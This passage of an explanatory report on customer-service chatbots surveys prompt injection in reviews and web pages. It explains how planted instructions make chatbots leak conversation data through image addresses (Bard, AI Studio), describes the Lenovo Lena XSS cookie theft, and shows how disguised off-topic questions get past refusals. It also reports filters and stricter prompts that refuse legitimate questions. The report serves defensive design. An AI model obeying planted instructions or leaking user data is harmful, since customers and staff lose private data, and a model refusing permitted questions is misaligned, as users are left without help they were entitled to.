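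Only 59% of the descriptions with fixed commands to ignore the original task were still in the results, the lowest share of any kind. When another language model had written and refined the instructions, between 87% and 98.5% were still there. Only this kind remained effective to the end, although the effective attacks lost an average of 13.8% of their success compared with the older kind of test.

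So the search weakens crude attacks but does little against well-written ones. The sorting step even helped some attacks, because the planted text could also manipulate the model that sorted the results. Yin and colleagues used one small model, Qwen3-8B, for both sorting and answering, and chose it partly because it is easy to manipulate. Their attacker also controlled a product's whole description, rather than just a review.

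When a plugin copies the customer's current page straight into the chatbot's context, it includes any reviews on that page, whatever the customer asks.

### What Google's 32% refers to

On 23 April 2026 Google published a survey of instructions planted in public web pages. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* concluded from it that reviews and other text from users can now contain instructions aimed at AI systems.

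Google searched for phrases typical of prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. It then used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. Many of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

The remaining instructions included pranks, requests to add context to a summary, attempts to keep AI systems away, and attempts to promote a business. Google also found instructions to steal data and instructions to destroy it, and labelled both groups malicious. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

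Google did not publish the number of detections, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The figure also counts planted instructions, whether or not any AI system followed them. It apparently leaves out promotional instructions, the kind of manipulation most likely to affect a shop's chatbot, because Google put them in a different category. Google described the malicious attempts as unsophisticated and thought many were experiments or pranks.

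The security company Forcepoint published a similar report. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the absolute numbers that Google left out. The researchers searched 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 archive and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Website operators had planted about 81% of the instructions themselves, often to stop AI companies from reusing their content. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from user comments and similar contributions.

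The same team found more cases through other sources. In the combined collection of 15,387 cases, about 1,040 instructions promoted content or a product, and 13 were attempts to extract secrets. Another 1,262 directed the model to send its user to a different website, but all of these instructions were on a single host. The real numbers are higher, because the researchers searched for known phrases, mostly in English, and could not see pages behind a login. Still, an ordinary shop's reviews are unlikely to contain such an instruction today.

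They also had 13 models summarise pages that contained 100 of these real instructions. When the models received a page as plain text, they followed the instruction 3.9% of the time. The smallest models did so 8% of the time, and the other groups between 2.4% and 3.4%. When the models received the page's full code, the rate fell to 1.1%, partly because the code shows which text is hidden from human readers and partly because some models failed on such long inputs. The chatbot plugins mostly pass on plain text, which is the riskier format.

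These rates are much lower than those in the water bottle test, probably because many of the real instructions were crude, while Kaya and colleagues had picked the best of five versions. In six cases, a model recognised the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

A rate of 4% can still hurt people if the review stays up. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software retrieves a planted review in 50 conversations a day. Two customers a day would then see the fraudulent link, or about 60 a month.

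### How displaying an answer can send data away

The harms described so far depend on a customer believing the answer. But in some chat windows, the browser acts on the answer before the customer has finished reading it.

Many chat windows turn parts of an answer into links and pictures. To display a picture, the browser requests it from the server named in the picture's address, which can also contain extra text. If a planted instruction gets the model to include words from the conversation in the address, the browser sends those words to whoever runs the server.

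| What the chat window does with an answer | What the reader has to do | What can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Shows plain text only | Copy an address by hand | Anything in the address |
| Makes links clickable | Click | Anything in the address |
| Loads pictures from any server | Nothing | Anything in the address |
| Runs code in the answer | Nothing | Possibly data outside the conversation, such as a login |

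Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* showed in 2023 how an outsider could use pictures to extract part of a user's conversation with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard had just gained access to users' documents and emails. The researcher planted instructions in a document, and when Bard read it during a conversation, it displayed a picture whose address contained the beginning of that conversation. Google restricted where pictures could come from, but the permitted sites included a Google service on which outsiders can run their own small programs. The researcher reported the flaw on 19 September, and Google confirmed a month later that the flaw was fixed.

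Bard could read private documents, which goes beyond what an answer-only chatbot can do. But it did not need a tool to send data, because the user's browser sent the data while displaying the answer.

Willison lists ChatGPT, Writer.com and Amazon Q among the other products that have had the same flaw. In a 2024 demonstration closer to the toaster shop example, the security researcher Johann Rehberger uploaded a set of employee reviews to Google AI Studio, a tool for trying out Google's models (Willison, 2024). Instructions planted in one of the reviews could make the chatbot leak summaries of the uploaded files through picture addresses.

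### Lenovo's support staff

People other than customers sometimes read a chatbot's manipulated answers. In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews described a flaw in Lena, a customer service chatbot that the computer maker Lenovo ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The "XSS" in the title of their report, Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), stands for cross-site scripting, which means getting someone else's browser to run planted code.

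A single message of about 400 characters got Lena to include web page code in an answer. Lenovo's software stored the answer in the conversation history without removing the code. When the user then asked for a human, a support agent opened the conversation, and the agent's browser ran the code too.

The code could send the attacker the agent's session cookie, which a browser uses to show that someone has already logged in. Fisher (2025) explained in *Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* that an attacker with that cookie could enter the support system without a password and read live chats. This would expose other customers' conversations, including messages Lena had never seen.

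Cybernews also suggested that an attacker might run commands on Lenovo's systems or install a backdoor, but the researchers did not try this. Doing so would require more than a stolen cookie. Lenovo acknowledged the flaw and said it had protected its systems. Cybernews does not report that any criminal exploited the flaw.

The attacker here was a user, so this was direct injection, and the victim was a member of staff. Lena's model also only wrote text. The mistake was in the software that displayed it, much as with Eurostar's chat window, but at Lenovo the code reached another person's screen.

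Such a mistake doesn't require a language model. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8349* (2025), an October 2025 notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the customer chat product Tawk. Someone could upload a PDF containing code through the chat, and the code would run in the browser of anyone else who opened the file. The institute rated the flaw's severity as medium.

### When a chatbot without tools can still leak

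According to Willison, the picture problem arises when a chatbot has access to private data, reads text that an outsider can influence, and displays pictures from any server in its chat window. Under these conditions, even a chatbot without tools can send data out.

The toaster assistant can easily meet all three conditions. It reads reviews, which anyone can write. A customer who wants to return a toaster may type a name, an address and an order number, so the conversation contains private data even if the shop keeps its own secrets out of the context. If the chat window loads pictures from any website, a planted review could make the assistant send those details to a stranger.

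Some risk remains even when a chatbot can't fetch text from outside. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* rated the picture flaw in another Google product as only medium because that product couldn't fetch such text. The flaw would still have worked against a user who pasted in a passage that an outsider had planted. A shop's customer might paste in a suspicious email, for example, to ask whether it is genuine.

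If the conversation contains nothing private, the attacker learns little of value even if the browser contacts their server. This will often be the case for an assistant that only compares toasters, but rarely for a pharmacy's chatbot, because the question itself may reveal an illness.

If the chat window shows only plain text, the browser sends nothing on its own. But the chatbot can still recommend the worst toaster or print a criminal's web address, which a trusting customer can type into the browser.

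The condition about private data also has to cover data outside the model's context. In Lenovo's case, Lena's answer could steal a login that was stored only in the browser of the employee who read the conversation. An operator therefore has to consider every screen where an answer may appear, including those of support staff and anyone who reviews the chat logs.

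## Which measures reduce these risks, and what do they cost?

Most of the failures so far happened because the model was free to write any sentence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that training or filters can make such a model reliably safe, so they recommend designs that restrict what it can do after it reads untrusted text. They wrote mainly about models that use tools, but the designs also suit chatbots that only answer questions. The table lists the most restrictive design first.

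| What the model does | Risks it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among approved replies | All four, if the replies are correct and contain no secrets | Unforeseen questions get no useful answer |
| Selects passages, which software shows word for word | Invented facts and promises, manipulated output, disclosure of the system prompt | Users must work out what the passage means for them |
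| Summarises passages without seeing the user's wording | Manipulated output, promises obtained by bargaining, disclosure of the system prompt | The answer can't take the user's circumstances into account |
| Writes freely and cites its sources | Some wrong answers, if users check them | Little usefulness, but most of the risk remains |

When a chatbot can only send approved replies, the model reads the customer's message and returns the number of a reply, and ordinary software displays the matching text. Someone who manipulates the model can at most get the wrong reply from the list. With this design, DPD's chatbot could not have written its poem. The model can still pick the wrong reply, such as the one about unwanted goods for a customer whose table is faulty. But staff can read 200 replies before launch, and when a rule changes they correct one text.

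Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar method for their furniture retailer. Software compares each message with a list of requests that honest customers might make, and lets it through only if it is close enough to one of them. This also blocks reasonable requests that nobody thought of.

### The medication leaflet chatbot

One example is a chatbot that answers questions about medicines by showing passages from their leaflets word for word. The leaflets are assumed to contain no planted instructions because the industry is heavily regulated, so the danger comes from users' messages and the model's own mistakes.

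Depending on the country, the law may forbid a chatbot that answers questions about a medicine's leaflet to discuss competitors or use anything outside the leaflet. If someone who takes sertraline, an antidepressant, asks whether paracetamol is safe for a headache, even "ask your doctor" could be a problem, because it is medical advice that the leaflet doesn't contain. When the leaflet gives a slight chance of nausea, the chatbot must not answer "no" to someone who asks whether they will feel sick.

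One design lets the model write an answer and cite the part of the leaflet that supports it. This makes the answer easier to check, but it may still be wrong, and a user can still get the model to make an unlawful statement.

In the stricter design, the model only finds the relevant passages, and the user sees only those passages. The safest way to build this is to have the model return passage numbers and software copy the text. The question about nausea then returns the leaflet's own sentence, and no message can make the chatbot show a sentence that isn't in the leaflet.

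The user's message still influences which passages appear. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a user could get the model to leave out the contraindications (the circumstances in which someone should not take the medicine). The answer could then be dangerous even though every sentence in it is genuine.

A user can word a question so that the answer leaves out a warning. Someone who does this on purpose mainly deceives themselves, although a screenshot of the answer could mislead others. An honest user can do it by accident. For example, "I know about the risks, just tell me the dose" may bring up the dose without the warning about blood thinners. An operator can prevent much of this by having the software show the main warnings with every answer, whatever the model selects. That makes every answer longer, and people tend to stop reading a warning they see each time.

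### Removing the question before the answer

A more user-friendly variant has a model summarise the selected passages without seeing the user's message, so the user can't tell it what to write. But a summary is new text, and it may leave out details such as "a slight chance of nausea". It may also add errors. Even the best model in Vectara's test included something unsupported in 3.3% of its summaries.

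The same method makes bargaining difficult. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose it for their example of a car buyer who tries to get a large discount. The model turns the buyer's message into a search for the latest offers. The software then removes the message, and the model writes its reply using only the search results. An answer-only version would search a fixed price list.

The model's rewording of the request may still contain some of the manipulation. For a medical chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore suggest a form without free-text fields, so that there is nowhere to enter an instruction. The chatbot then has to answer without any information the form doesn't ask for.

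### Counting reviews instead of reading them together

When a chatbot answers from product reviews, the reviews are the untrusted text. If the model reads all the toaster reviews together, one planted review can change what it writes about every toaster. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose processing each review separately, with the model filling in only fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". Ordinary software can then count the results and rank the toasters.

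Suppose overheating is one of the categories, and 30 of a toaster's 40 reviews complain about it. One planted review can only change that to 30 out of 41, and it can't affect any other toaster. A seller could still write many fake reviews, but those also distort star ratings. The shop loses flexibility, because a customer who wants to know whether thick bread fits gets no answer unless somebody made that a category.

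Asking the model to cite reviews is a weaker defence. The citations may show why it recommended one toaster but not why it didn't recommend another, so a review that discredits a competing toaster can go unnoticed.

### Writing freely with citations

Many operators will still want the model to write freely, because this makes a chatbot more convenient than a search box. GOV.UK Chat works this way. The Government Digital Service reports that subject experts and automated tools judged 76% of its answers accurate in the earliest benchmark and now judge 90% accurate. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question.

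Links to sources help users catch false statements more than omissions. Public Sector Network describes an answer in which the chatbot left out a threshold and didn't ask for the information needed to tell whether it applied. A user who doesn't know the threshold exists has little reason to open the link. LITRG, a British group that explains tax to people on low incomes, tested the chatbot in May 2026 and also warns that answers drawn only from official guidance can be incomplete.

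### Topic filters and the customers they turn away

A topic filter is a separate check, often by a second model, on whether a message is within the chatbot's remit. It adds to the protection of a strict system prompt, which stopped every ordinary request for code in the water bottle experiment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a filter that can only accept or reject a message may let through a request for a rude poem if the same message also asks about sofas.

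*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of telling a filter what an assistant is for. Most of the researchers work at Uber, which uses the filter in production. They tested it on 2,180 messages to and from four imaginary assistants, for office work, Slack, banking and travel. With only a general description of the assistant, the filter caught 57.3% of off-topic messages. With a list of allowed requests, which the researchers revised once after studying the filter's mistakes, it caught 93.5%. With a list of forbidden requests, it caught only 14.5%, because nobody can list everything an assistant is not for. Using both lists raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%.

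Even a good filter can block more legitimate messages than off-topic ones. If 200 of a shop's 10,000 daily messages are off-topic, a filter with the revised list's rates would block 187 of them and about 350 of the 9,800 legitimate messages.

Real traffic may be easier to filter than the test messages, since software or another language model generated most of them. Uber's filter approved 99% to 100% of the legitimate queries in three sets chosen to represent production traffic, but it also let through 15% of a set of generic attacks. The smallest model tested approved only 49% to 67% of the same legitimate queries. An operator that picks a small filter model to save money could block a third or more of its customers' legitimate questions.

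Harmless questions that contain alarming words are particularly likely to trip a filter. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tested 238 harmless questions about compliance, and the share blocked ranged from 35.7% to 0.4%, depending on the filter. *CivicShield* (2026) gives the example of a citizen who asks a health benefits chatbot about "controlled substances". It also warns that the errors of several filters add up. If three independent filters each block 3% of legitimate questions, together they block

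1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7%

*CivicShield* proposes that an alarm from a single filter should only raise a risk score, and that the chatbot should refer some doubtful cases to other help instead of refusing them.

Flanagan, a writer for Which?, asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate and got replies such as "I cannot give advice". On the third attempt, the chatbot withheld its answer because it might be misleading or amount to professional advice, and told her to rephrase. She did, and it still wouldn't answer. The filter arguably worked as intended, since the chatbot isn't supposed to give advice. But the government could explain its published rules on gifts and allowances without advising anyone.

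Stricter instructions can also make a chatbot refuse legitimate questions. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) added a reminder after each user message that told the model to focus on its system prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then refused 94% of disguised off-topic questions, up from 37%, but accepted only 57% of legitimate questions, down from 97%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the same reminder raised refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85% and barely changed how often the model accepted legitimate ones. An operator can't tell which result to expect without testing legitimate questions as well as attacks.

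### Declining, asking back and handing over

A chatbot can avoid some wrong answers by declining to answer when it is unsure. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested removed about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers, but also about a seventh of its right ones.

GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, then out of 100 such questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, nine get a wrong or incomplete one, and 12 get none. The estimate is rough because the two rates may come from different samples.

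Asking the user for more information can be better than declining to answer. The Government Digital Service added clarifying questions to GOV.UK Chat after pilot users phrased things in ways it couldn't answer with confidence. These questions make the conversation longer, and each answer already takes an average of 10.7 seconds. When the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot can give what the Government Digital Service calls a "partial" answer, which points the user to the most relevant guidance available.

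Some users need help from a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot at the British bank NatWest that asks customers about suspected fraud, scams and disputed payments. It also sorts their cases for specialist teams, so it does more than answer questions. A separate model checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to stop, and directs them to help such as a specialist phone line.

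The bank reports that the system hands over more than 90% of the customers who need a person (recall) and that more than 90% of its hand-overs are necessary (precision). If 50 of 1,000 customers need a person and both rates are exactly 90%, the system misses five of them and sends five others to staff unnecessarily.

NatWest measured this with a set of trigger phrases, but a frightened customer may not use any of them. The bank also used a language model to rate the conversations. The model's ratings matched those of human experts 79% to 92% of the time for qualities such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time for empathy and frustration. For yes-or-no ratings, that is not much better than chance. Operators should therefore have people review the conversations in which customers are upset.

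An answer-only chatbot can hand a customer over to a person by showing a phone number or a button for the customer to press. It should not claim to have passed the message on. The main cost is staff, because a hand-over only helps if someone answers. GOV.UK Chat has no hand-over yet, but the Government Digital Service is working on one. Some pilot users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their details.

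### Fixed wording, a smaller context and plain text

For questions about prices, refunds and deadlines, the operator can have the model identify the subject and software supply the text. The model might return a sofa's product number, and the software would show the price from the current list. Users can't bargain that price down because the model doesn't write it. The model could still contradict the price in its next sentence, so on these subjects the software should show only the approved text.

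Air Canada's chatbot could have shown the airline's bereavement rule in fixed wording. The text would have had to come from the same source as the website, or the airline would again have had two official versions of the rule. There is little experimental evidence on fixed wording, but the argument for it doesn't depend on how well a model behaves.

Keeping secrets and other people's data out of the chatbot's context reduces the risk of a leak, because the chatbot can't reveal information it doesn't have. Instructing it to keep the information secret is no substitute. Preparing the material takes the operator time. If a shop removes old customer emails from its search index, it also loses the useful explanations in them, unless someone rewrites the explanations without the names.

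If the chat window shows answers as plain text, the browser won't load images from outside sites or run code planted in an answer. But users lose the clickable links they need to check the sources. As a compromise, the model can name the passage it used, and the software can build the link from the operator's own list of pages.

### What 300 successful tests prove

Suppose a shop tests its chatbot with 300 randomly chosen customer questions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^300. The upper limit of the rate, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

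(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

With 10,000 conversations a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 100. When no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 trials without a failure would lower the limit to 0.1%, or ten failures a day.

This works only if the trials are representative and independent. Questions written by staff tend to be clearer and more complete than those customers ask, and a shop that tests 300 rewordings of one question about returns learns little about deliveries. The result also goes out of date when the operator changes the model, the system prompt or the documents.

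The limit doesn't hold against users who search for failures, because they don't choose their messages at random. Suppose one message in 100,000 makes the chatbot offer a free sofa. A test with 300 random messages would miss this failure 99.7% of the time. Someone who finds such a message can send it every day and post it online for others to use.

Lei and colleagues gave models 21 narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers, and asked each 3,351 factual questions unrelated to the job. They then used another model to disguise the questions as relevant. GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain questions but only 63% of the disguised ones, so a shop that had tested it with only the plain ones would have badly underestimated how often users could get it to answer off-topic questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 refused at least 95% of both kinds, and newer models may do better. But Lei and colleagues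 warn that a high score doesn't make a model safe, and they got leading models to answer an off-topic coding question by disguising it further.

Once a chatbot has answered one off-topic question, it can become more likely to answer others in the same conversation. In the test of a human resources assistant, Llama 3.3 70B at first refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% after it had answered a single disguised question.

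According to the Government Digital Service, its safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat during the pilots. If the attempts had been independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.6%, but they were whatever pilot users happened to try, and a successful attempt may have gone unnoticed. The service also had specialists, including some from Britain's AI Security Institute, attack the chatbot. That is a better test against determined users, although it finds particular weaknesses and doesn't produce a failure rate.

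### Correcting people who have already read the answer

To trace a wrong answer, an operator needs a log of the question, the answer, the retrieved passages and the versions of the model and system prompt. Most of the plugin dashboards that Kaya and colleagues examined left out the retrieved passages. The Government Digital Service reviews its conversation logs and uses software to flag possible problems for people to check. Logs also create a risk, because they record whatever customers type, including details of illnesses and account numbers. The operator has to restrict access to the logs and delete them after a reasonable time, but keep them long enough for complaints to arrive.

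Correcting the document protects only customers who ask later. Suppose a shop finds that an old returns policy was in its search index for 12 days and that its chatbot used the policy in 480 conversations. The shop can email the 100 customers who had logged in, but it can't contact the other 380. It can also post a notice in the chat window and on the returns page, and honour the old policy for anyone who asked during those 12 days. This costs some money, but it saves customers from spending a year pursuing a refund, as Moffatt did.

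Operators seem to have given less thought to notifying people who received wrong answers than to preventing errors. The Government Digital Service's posts describe how it finds and fixes mistakes, but not how it would reach people who have already acted on one. Who Gives A Crap could write to the customer it had misinformed because it had their email address. An operator with anonymous users should decide before launch where it would publish a correction.

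### Insurance and its exclusions

An operator can try to insure against some of the cost of errors, but ordinary business policies are becoming less likely to cover it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. The broad version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury, according to the law firm Fenwick. A narrower version, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes only cover for personal or advertising injury, which normally includes defamation. Insurers can choose whether to use the forms, but *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", reports that Verisk, the company behind the forms, expects insurers to add them quickly.

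The broad exclusion would affect a pharmacy whose chatbot approves ibuprofen for a customer on warfarin, and either version would affect a shop whose chatbot invents a safety recall for a manufacturer's cots. Neither would have mattered to Air Canada, because general liability policies don't normally cover a purely financial loss such as an overpaid fare. A company would usually claim for that under errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in its services. But Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report that the insurer Berkley has added "Absolute AI Exclusions" to such policies too.

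In May 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a specialised policy developed by the start-up Armilla. It pays legal fees and damages if a customer or another third party sues over harm from an underperforming AI tool, according to Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025). Maximum cover has since risen to $25 million per organisation, according to FFNews' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026).

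The word "underperforming" limits what the policy covers. The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reports Armilla's view that the policy would have covered Air Canada's case if the chatbot had performed significantly worse than expected. If an insurer accepts a chatbot that gets 2% of its answers wrong, and the rate stays at 2%, the operator has no claim against the insurer, even though a customer harmed by one of those answers might have a good claim against the operator. Such a policy seems most useful against a sudden drop in accuracy, for instance after a model update.

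The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a company may also wrongly assume it has no cover and fail to make a claim that its policy would have paid.

### A shop, a bank and a health service

A small shop can let the model write freely about products and assembly, with links to its own pages. It should use fixed wording for prices, discounts and returns, where a wrong answer costs it money. The simplest way to deal with reviews is to leave them out of the search index. The shop also needs a spending cap and someone who reads a sample of conversations each week. A strict topic filter is probably not worth it, because blocking hundreds of customers would hurt the shop more than an occasional off-topic answer.

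A bank has more reason to restrict the model, because its customers' questions often involve deadlines. When someone reports a lost card, fraud or a disputed payment, the chatbot should show an approved reply with the right phone number or address and the time limit. The model can write more freely when it explains how a type of account works. A filter based on a list of allowed requests makes sense for a bank. The bank can accept some false refusals if every refusal shows a way to reach a person, but it then has to employ enough people to answer.

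The best starting point for a health service is a chatbot that shows passages word for word, with the main warnings added by software. If a patient describes signs of an emergency, the chatbot should show an approved message first. It should also ask about symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned, using a list written by clinicians. The service should test all this with members of the public, since simulated patients did better than real ones in the medical trial. The chatbot will be less pleasant to use than ChatGPT, and if it is too strict, some patients may give up and ask ChatGPT instead, which won't show them the service's warnings.
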